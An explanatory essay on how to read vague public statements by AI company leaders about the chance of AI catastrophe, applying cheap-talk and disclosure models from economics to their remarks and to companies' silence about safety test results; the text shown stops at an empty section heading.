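# How to interpret vague statements about risk by AI executives

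## What have AI leaders said about risk, and in what ways are the statements vague?

Journalists, legislators and investors often ask the heads of AI companies how likely their technology is to cause a catastrophe, and they seldom get a full answer. On 30 July 2026, a reporter for the celebrity-news site TMZ asked Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, on Capitol Hill what percentage chance there was that AI would wipe out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low". According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he would not give a number or even a range, and said that anyone willing to give an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

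People in the field call the figure the reporter wanted p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide published in September 2026, explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that the meaning of "doom" varies with the speaker. Some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a future in which humans no longer control their own society. A usable estimate therefore needs to specify an outcome and a time span as well as a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave one such estimate in September 2026, amid the uproar over a colleague's resignation. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

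Chief executives usually leave out at least one of those parts. An answer is strategically vague when the speaker could say more, or be more precise, but doesn't because precision would harm them. Many vague answers are not strategic, since the speaker may have nothing more precise to say. Readers can rarely tell the two apart from the wording alone, so it helps to sort the answers first by what they leave out.

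### Forms of vagueness

Altman's "very low" is a hedge, a word or clause that weakens a claim. One listener may take it to mean one in a million and another one in fifty, and both readings fit what he said. Other hedges are even less informative. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said of the odds of extinction, "It's not zero," and added that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Her answer rules out flat denial of the risk, which some AI executives have offered, but it is equally consistent with odds of 0.001% and 90%.

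Statements that include a number can be just as hard to interpret. On 17 September 2025, an interviewer at an Axios event asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also quotes him on a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a middling future, so either "badly" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe or Amodei was speaking loosely. He didn't specify a date or an outcome, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* and other reports supplied their own outcomes.

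The best-documented change of subject, from extinction to jobs, took place at a US Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, where Altman testified. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has collected executives' remarks on extinction risk, traces the statement to a February 2015 post on Altman's blog. In the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal immediately suggests that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", calls that his own biggest nightmare, and asks what Altman's is. Altman replied that he expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to replace them, and he described GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature".

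Gary Marcus, a professor testifying beside Altman, then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus said. When Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

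Blumenthal is partly responsible for Altman's first answer, because he had suggested that the quotation might be about jobs. The second answer is harder to attribute to Blumenthal. The question was clear by then, and Altman replied with a phrase that could describe either a flood of election disinformation or human extinction. He was willing to discuss the topic at other times. In January 2023 he had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and by the end of May he had signed a public statement about extinction.

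A non-answer is a reply that does not supply what the questioner asked for, such as a change of subject, a refusal or a plea of ignorance. In a November 2024 exchange that Lovely transcribes, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he had never liked the term and turned to the economic benefits of AI. He had already formed an estimate by then, because he had answered the same question in October 2023. He put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, taking into account failures of the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that cannot cope. Ten months after the refusal, he gave a number again.

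An omission leaves out a relevant fact that nobody asked for directly. In September 2024 Altman published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", about what AI would bring. As Lovely points out, the essay does not mention extinction, and the only risk Altman names is disruption to employment, which he plays down. A reader who knew Altman only from that essay would not guess that he had written the sentence Blumenthal read out.

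Some companies say very little about risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compiled a record of what each company had said about it up to November 2025. The record has little on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. In mid-2025 the institute found no discussion by him or the company of extreme risks. DeepSeek may not have chosen this silence, as the institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval. The few later statements did not directly address extreme risks. DeepSeek's head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails in September 2025. Soon afterwards one of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, chiefly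 because it would end human work.

### Who has said what

The closest AI leaders have come to a common position is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google are not among the signatories, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, a senior vice-president at Google and two co-founders of xAI are.

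The statement contains no probability, date or commitment, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can both sign it. That was more or less the purpose. The Center wanted a text short enough to overcome people's difficulty in voicing such concerns, and it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them. This kind of vagueness makes agreement easier and doesn't require anyone to be hiding their views.

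Altman's public tone has changed more than any other leader's. He sounded alarmed in 2015 and early 2023, then cheerful for a long stretch. In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a 2025 essay he wrote that living through the arrival of much more capable AI would feel "impressive but manageable". His tone changed again six weeks after his "very low" statement. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Within days he had named two ways AI could go "very badly", which Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, summarised as humans losing control of AI and AI concentrating enormous power in a few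 hands.

In October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). His autumn answers are more specific than those he gave in July about which outcomes matter, but they address what would be acceptable, whereas the TMZ reporter had asked what was likely. A person can consistently believe that a disaster is very improbable and that nobody should run the risk of it, so the autumn statements do not show whether Altman's estimate had changed.

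Amodei's risk estimate has barely moved, from 10 to 25% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, but his emphasis has changed a lot. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. A month later, in an interview where he refused to give a number, he said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In January 2026 he wrote a 38-page essay, previewed in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), which said that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and warned of civilization-scale damage. In September 2026 he asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

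Hassabis has given much the same answer for years. On the Lex Fridman podcast in July 2025, he said he had no p(doom) number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there". He called the risk "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He had given nearly the same answer on an earlier podcast, Hard Fork, arguing that if scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply, then nobody knows, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He has since become more definite about what he supports. At Stanford in June 2026, he said he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In September, he called the direction of Amodei's slowdown proposal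 "correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. According to the Future of Life Institute, he told senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and told a Saudi summit in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI going "bad". "Bad" is vague in the same way as Amodei's "badly". In July 2025, just after releasing a new model, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well and that, if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. By September 2026 he too was backing a slowdown.

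Pichai's best-known remark about AI risk is misleading when quoted only in part. In June 2025, Fridman asked him for the probability that AI would destroy human civilization, and offered his own figure of about 10%. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gives no number. He argues that if the danger really were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to reduce it, so the danger partly corrects itself. He is therefore "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". "Pretty high" describes the risk before people respond, so quoting only that phrase leaves out his optimism about the risk after they do. He has emphasized different risks elsewhere. He told CBS in April 2023 that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology, and told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could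 be "missing out".

Nadella and Zuckerberg have been the least worried. When CBS asked Nadella in February 2023 whether an AI that ends humanity was a real concern, he said that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", and that the way to deal with it was to make sure it never ran away, which few people would dispute. Four months later he told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, also in Lovely's collection, that nothing he or others in the field would be working on "in the next year" came near existential risk. This claim is fairly clear and covers a specific period, but it leaves open the risk in later years.

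### Four explanations for the same words

The simplest explanation for a vague answer is that the speaker does not know. Hassabis and Ibrahim both say they don't, and people who give numbers often admit the same. Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios observed that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, someone who gives a number may know no more than someone who doesn't. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a precise figure such as 14%, but a weaker reason to decline to give a range, because a wide range conveys the uncertainty.

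Executives who were concealing their views would sound the same as those who weren't. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. Lovely noticed that Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI came closer to profit. The timing hints at concealment, but an honest person's fears can also fade when several generations of a technology arrive without disaster. Speakers can also exaggerate their fears. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, some critics took Hubinger's 10% estimate for marketing by fear, which would mean his private estimate is lower.

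Legal caution is another possible reason for vagueness. A witness before Congress has reason to prefer "significant harm" to a forecast that someone may later quote back to them, and so does the head of a company preparing a stock-market listing, as both Altman and Amodei were in 2026. None of the leaders quoted here has cited legal advice as the reason for an answer, but a careful lawyer would advise them not to. DeepSeek's silence fits best in this category, if an instruction from the state counts as law.

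Finally, a fuller answer might reveal something dangerous or valuable. A detailed explanation of how a model could help someone build a weapon would itself give some help, and companies guard their methods from rivals. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had been trained on: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." These concerns are a good explanation for silence about training data or test results, but a weaker one for silence about an overall probability, because an estimate such as "about 5%" would be of almost no use to a terrorist or a competitor.

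Outside evidence does not always distinguish between the four. In May 2023 the software firm Humanloop published a summary of a conversation with Altman, in which he said that existing models were not dangerous and that regulating them would be a big mistake. Humanloop later replaced the post with a notice that it had removed the content at OpenAI's request. Lovely suspects the conversation was too candid for Altman's liking. OpenAI could equally have wanted to protect its plans, or to keep a loose remark away from regulators and courts.

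"Very low" is no easier to interpret. Altman may have had no more precise estimate, or he may have had a higher one that he did not want to share. He also headed a company that intended to go public, and he was in Washington partly to discuss models that OpenAI had not yet released, so the reasons behind any figure might have been confidential even if the figure was not. He could have said "very low" in any of these cases. The question from here on is how a listener can tell them apart.

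## What can a listener learn from talk that costs the speaker nothing?

When Altman called the odds of extinction "very low", he committed himself to nothing, and the reporter had no way to check the answer. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and people rely on them constantly. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, Dean (2017) gives the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members can believe one another without proof because they all want the same outcome. An AI executive and the public also share some interests, since neither wants a catastrophe. But the executive may want the public to think the risk is lower, or higher, than it is.

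### How much a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models talk between two people whose interests only partly overlap. The speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Even if both knew the truth, they would want different actions, and the size of that difference determines how much the speaker can convey.

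Suppose the speaker knows the level of some risk, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listener, who initially considers every value equally likely, has to estimate it. The listener wants the estimate to be right, but the speaker wants it to be 0.05 below the truth, and the listener knows this. For both of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one they want.

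When a speaker wants a risk to seem lower than it is, the listener has no stable way to translate exact figures into estimates, because each correction for understatement gives the speaker a reason to understate further. Suppose the speaker knows that the risk is 0.40 but wants the listener to believe it is 0.35. If the listener believed any number the speaker gave, the speaker would say 0.35. If the listener expected this and added 0.05, the speaker would say 0.30.

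Coarse messages can be informative because they prevent the speaker from understating the risk by a small amount. Suppose the speaker can only say "low", "high" or "very high", and the listener estimates the risk at 0.27 after hearing "low" and 0.70 after hearing "high". A speaker who knows the risk is 0.70 but wants the listener to believe it is 0.65 will truthfully say "high", because 0.70 is much closer to 0.65 than 0.27 is.

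The boundaries between the messages follow from the speaker's own preferences. Let "low" cover risks from 0 to x, "high" those from x to y, and "very high" those from y to 1. On hearing a message, the listener's best estimate is the midpoint of its range. A speaker whose risk is exactly x must be indifferent between saying "low" and "high", since otherwise speakers just to one side of x would switch messages. That speaker wants an estimate of x − 0.05, which must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges:

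x − 0.05 = ½ [x/2 + (x + y)/2], which simplifies to y = 2x − 0.2.

The same reasoning at the boundary y gives 1 = 2y − x − 0.2. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 3x = 1.6, so x is about 0.53 and y about 0.87.

| Message | Range of true risk | Width of range | Listener's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "High" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
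| "Very high" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

"Low" covers more than half of all possible risks, and "very high" covers only the top 13%, so the reassuring message is the vaguest. This is because speakers with moderately high risks are tempted to say "low". They lose that temptation only if "low" covers so wide a range that listeners who hear it would estimate a lower risk than even these speakers want.

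Each range is narrower than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the speaker's bias. This limits the number of possible messages. With four messages, the top range would need a width of −0.05, which is impossible. With two, the upper range has a width of (1 − 4b)/2, where b is the bias, and this width reaches zero when b is 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the speaker's messages convey nothing, and the listener should keep an estimate of 0.5 whatever the speaker says.

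At a bias of 0.05, talk still reduces the listener's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.13. The speaker gains nothing from the bias, because the listener allows for it. The listener's estimates are correct on average, and the bias only makes them less precise. Before learning the risk, the speaker would therefore prefer to be bound to tell the exact truth.

There is always another outcome, which game theorists call babbling, where the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores it. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, the outcome with the most messages is better on average for both sides. That is a reason to expect people to reach it, but they may not. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof of the central theorem, which still holds.

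Based on the model, a listener should give a phrase like "very low" a wide range if people with higher private estimates would also want to use it. The numbers in the table do not apply to Altman, because few people start out thinking that every probability of extinction from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and nobody knows the size of his bias, if he has one. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the risk, whereas Hassabis and Ibrahim say they don't. Dean notes that the messages in the model have no meaning beyond the ranges they stand for, and that the names of football teams would work just as well. The model covers only claims that nobody can check, which excludes test results, since a listener can ask why a company has withheld them.

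The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. If the speaker wanted the listener's estimate to be 0.05 too high, the ranges in the table would be reversed. Reassurance would be precise, because the lowest message would cover only risks below 0.13, but warnings would be vague, because the highest would cover everything above 0.47.

### Which way are AI executives biased?

Many critics think AI leaders exaggerate. A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also advertising the product's power, which may attract investors and engineers. Talk of a future catastrophe can also distract legislators from AI's current harms, such as misinformation and biased decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects such claims from the press and sets them out as a formal argument. One of its sources is a 2023 editorial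 in which *Nature* argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation.

Warnings could also help a company shape regulation in its favour. *Open (For Business)*, a paper on the politics of open AI models, pointed out that OpenAI had argued against openly releasing models above a certain level of capability. Few companies had the resources to reach that level, so such a rule would mostly have constrained OpenAI's rivals. According to the paper, the argument also advertised the power of OpenAI's own models.

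These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence that warnings have had the supposed effect. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while executives were talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the growth and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted money and made people worry. They also note that many of those who signed the 2023 extinction statement were academics and others who may have had no commercial stake in it. These are good objections to the claim that warnings brought in the money, but they don't rule out that some executives hoped they would. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a question on which people in the field still disagree.

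The opposite suspicion is that leaders play the risk down so that investors don't sell and legislators don't regulate. The best evidence for this comes from the companies that had the most to gain if fear helped sell AI. In December 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and the AI boom had made them far richer. That month, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Lovely reviewed the public remarks of the heads of the world's largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current head who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

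Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on television that year, called for regulation but did not answer the question. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about benefits that would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. Lovely found no public statement on the subject from C.C. Wei, who runs the chip manufacturer TSMC.

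Some of these people may not believe in the risk, but in Zuckerberg's case there is evidence of a motive. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers for support. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. In 2024 Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that its warnings were a bid for regulation in general, although a company can oppose rules that burden itself while favouring rules that burden its rivals.

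The record of the largest companies is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple sells phones and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so neither needs to persuade anyone that one particular model is uniquely powerful. A young laboratory that has to raise billions of dollars may need to do that. But Lovely attributes the more optimistic tone that Altman and Amodei adopted as their companies grew to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the founders' concern privately with nearly everyone relevant, told him that it was usually genuine. This is also cheap talk, and the employee has an interest in how the company looks.

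That trend reversed in the autumn of 2026, when Altman and Amodei both sounded more alarmed while their companies were preparing to sell shares. This suggests that leaders don't always reassure the public when money is at stake, though the earlier softening suggests that warnings aren't always good marketing either. Either man could also have changed his mind. The evidence suggests that heads of large, diversified companies tend to play the risk down. Leaders of specialist AI laboratories probably play it up or down depending on which audience they most want to influence at the time.

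### When several audiences hear one statement

When an AI executive speaks in public, investors, legislators, customers, rivals and employees all hear the same statement. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. In their model, the world is in one of two states, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two audiences' actions. The speaker can be believed if, in both states, telling the truth gives the speaker at least as high a payoff as lying.

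In this invented case, an executive wants investors to think the risk is low, so that they keep investing, and wants government officials to think it is high, so that they restrain all the companies at once. The table shows what the executive gains by telling each audience the truth rather than misleading it.

| Audience | Risk is high | Risk is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors, in private | −2 | +3 |
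| Officials, in private | +3 | −2 |
| Both, in public | +1 | +1 |

In private, the executive would tell investors that the risk was low and officials that it was high, whatever the truth, so neither audience should believe the claim. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, and the incentives to understate and exaggerate the risk offset each other. The executive then does best by being honest whether the risk is high or low, which makes the claim credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is prosperous and its trade union to think it is poor.

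A second audience can also make an executive less honest. If the company's own safety researchers replace the officials, and the executive gains 1 by telling them the truth in either state, a private conversation with them would be informative. In public, however, an executive who admitted that the risk was high would lose 2 with investors and gain only 1 with the researchers. The executive would therefore call the risk low in both states, and the researchers would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that public treaty negotiations could turn into empty posturing for the same reason. It would also explain the complaint from the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 that executives sound sensible in the press and afraid in private.

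Sometimes a speaker prefers to reveal nothing even though an honest public statement would be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. Each will stay for an even chance of promotion but will leave on learning that the other has been chosen, so the boss does better to keep the choice secret. An AI executive could be in the same position if safety-minded researchers stay as long as the executive might stop a dangerous project, and investors stay as long as the executive might not. Saying clearly whether the project would be stopped would lose one group, while saying "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" need not lose either.

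In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between a speaker and the original listener. Vague wording can also let a speaker reach one audience while hiding their intent from another. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) describes a game in which a schemer tried to recruit an accomplice to take money from a third player. Schemers were more likely to send a vague message, such as "Some things are better left unsaid", when a "cop" was watching, and the accomplice usually understood and joined in.

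### What makes talk credible

The basic model assumes that lying itself has no downside for the speaker, but a false statement can bring penalties or embarrassment, and many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied speakers who face such deterrents. They may still exaggerate, but a listener can learn more from them than from speakers who face none. The deterrents must be substantial, though. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the deterrents weaken, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

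Dislike of lying also makes vagueness attractive, because a vague statement can mislead without being false. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010; journal version 2011) tested whether people would use vagueness this way. Students at Tilburg University played in pairs. One, the leader, knew whether the value of a joint project was zero, middling or high. The leader chose whether to contribute and sent a message about the value, and the follower then decided whether to contribute. A middling value was inconvenient for the leader because a follower who knew it would earn most by not contributing, even though both players did better if both contributed than if neither did.

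Some leaders had to name a single value. When the true value was middling, they lied 72% of the time, usually by calling it high. Other leaders could also name several values or send a blank message. In this group, false claims about a single value fell to 32%, and 40% of messages were vague. Leaders in both groups plainly told the truth 28% of the time, so vagueness had replaced some of the lies without making leaders more forthcoming.

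A vague message should have made followers suspicious, because leaders named a high value precisely in more than three-quarters of cases and were about twice as likely to be vague when the value was middling than when it was high. But followers did not draw that inference. When the leader had contributed, they contributed 79% of the time after a blank message and 87% of the time after hearing that the value was high, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The sample was small, and hiding the truth here could help both players, which makes it more forgivable than misleading the public about a danger. Still, a listener could easily make the same mistake with a chief executive.

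A newer experiment comes closer to the choice between saying "very low" and giving a number. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, showed 500 people the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. About half of them chose a number and a phrase to describe that chance, then picked one of the two to send to a listener. They sent the phrase 14% of the time when they earned more for an accurate guess by the listener, and 35 to 40% of the time when they earned more for a high guess or for a low one. In a second study, academics describing research findings to policymakers shifted towards words by a similar amount.

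Senders were also less honest when they used words. When they were paid to make the listener guess high, 49% of their verbal phrases overstated the truth by more than three percentage points, compared with 26% of their numbers. Listeners didn't correct for this enough, even when the experimenters told them what the sender stood to gain. The other half of the senders chose between a single number and a ten-point range, and they too were much more likely to avoid the number when they had something to gain. So an executive who offers a range gives more information than one who says "very low", but can still slant it.

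Choosing words over numbers is therefore some evidence that a speaker wants to persuade. The evidence is weaker in Altman's case than in the laboratory, because Thaler and colleagues gave every sender good information about the true probability, and Altman may have had none.

Repeated dealings can also keep speakers honest, since people who catch someone in a falsehood may not believe their next statement. This works best for claims with a date. In April 2024, Zuckerberg said that nothing in the works for the next year came near existential risk, and people could judge that claim in 2025. But no ordinary sequence of events would disprove an estimated 10% chance of extinction at some unspecified time, so an executive can repeat such a figure for years with little risk to their reputation.

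Listeners can also give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest. In the worked example, the speaker wanted the risk to seem low, and the most precise message was "very high". With a real person, a listener has to identify the speaker's interest before hearing the answer. Otherwise the listener can easily treat any welcome statement as a candid admission and any unwelcome one as spin. A warning from Huang would carry more weight than his comparison with microwaves, because his company profits from the AI boom. Timing can also help. Lovely thinks the founders' statements from a decade ago are probably close to what they believed then. Altman published his alarmed blog post in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was founded, when he had less reason to calm investors or promote a product. The post is good evidence of his view in 2015 but much weaker evidence of his view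 now.

The remaining remedy is to look beyond talk for costly signals, which are acts that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief they express. Such an act can even be pure waste. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a speaker can convey more by destroying money than by words alone. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $1 billion. A leader who thinks the delay prevents a serious chance of disaster may find it worth the money, while a leader who thinks the danger is negligible would refuse. But if the delay also brings $1 billion worth of good publicity, both would agree to it, and an observer could not tell which belief a leader held. The pauses and delays that AI companies announced in 2026 are informative only to the extent that they cost the companies more than they brought in.

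## What does a refusal or an omission reveal?

Much of what AI companies know is easier to check than an executive's estimate of the odds of extinction. If a company has tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could publish the result for outsiders to examine. Listeners can learn more from silence about such a result than from silence about a private opinion.

### Why silence about evidence should collapse

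Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the central argument in 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, but can say nothing or be vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have done better to say "at least three". Being vague doesn't help the seller either, because buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. A seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

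The same reasoning applies to AI companies that want the public to think they are safe. Suppose their safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest, and each has a test result showing its exact level. At first, only companies above 0.9 publish. The public then assumes that a silent company is at 0.45, the average of the rest. Every silent company above 0.45 would therefore do better to publish. Once they have, the average of the silent companies falls to about 0.23, which gives those between 0.23 and 0.45 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the least safe company has nothing to gain by publishing.

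*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that any withheld facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a company ran twenty comparable safety tests and had room to report five, readers should assume that the other fifteen results were no better than the weakest of the five.

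Readers can do this only if they know that the company ran twenty tests. Milgrom points out that the buyers in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", something real buyers can seldom do.

The argument also depends on other assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* (2024), a review of this research, lists eight. Companies must know their own quality fully, be able to disclose it at no cost, and not compete strategically with one another. Quality must vary along a single scale, and the public must know how it is distributed across the market. Customers must all want the same thing, be willing to pay for any improvement, and draw the right conclusion from a company's silence.

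Most of these assumptions probably don't fully hold for AI companies. For example, few members of the public know how dangerous AI models can be, and this can keep even the safer companies quiet. The review compares this to cigarette manufacturers, which were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because disclosure could reduce demand for the whole industry. An AI company with a fairly good result on a bioweapons test might likewise hesitate to publish it, because that would alert customers to a danger they had not considered.

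### When the company may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

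To see how much this weakens the argument, suppose that each company has a test result with probability q, regardless of how safe the company is. Companies without a result have to stay silent, and those with one publish it if it is above some threshold t. A company with a result of exactly t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t equals the average safety of all silent companies.

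Two groups are silent. A share 1 − q of all companies have no result, and their average safety is ½. A further share qt have a result below t, and their average safety is t/2. The average across both groups is therefore

t = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt],

which simplifies to qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0. The solution is t = √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)].

| Chance that a company has a result (q) | Average safety of silent companies (t) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
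| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A company's silence about a result is worse news the more certain the public is that the company has one. If the company is as likely as not to have a result, the public's estimate of its safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.41, and most silent companies are hiding nothing. If the company almost certainly has a result, the estimate falls to 0.09.

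A listener can therefore learn something just by finding out whether a test took place. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* later showed that firms disclose worse news when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm has information. A whistleblower could push an AI company to publish a test result by revealing only that the company had run the test. So could the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for. If the framework promises a certain test before every release, the company can't easily claim after a release that it has no result.

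A company's unsupported statement that it has not run a test is much less useful, because a company with a bad result could say the same. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) assumes that nobody can prove their own ignorance, and notes that letting people claim ignorance without proof would not change its results.

Companies can also choose not to find out whether a model is dangerous. If listeners interpret silence correctly, a company that knows no more than they do can't expect a test to improve its reputation on average, because the possible gain from a good result is offset by the possible loss from a bad one. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) gives an example in which the sender gathers evidence only if doing so is cheap and the cost of certifying it is neither too high nor too low. A missing test is therefore not a sign that the model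 would have failed it, but it may indicate how much the company wanted to know, especially if the test was cheap and the danger obvious.

### When disclosure is costly

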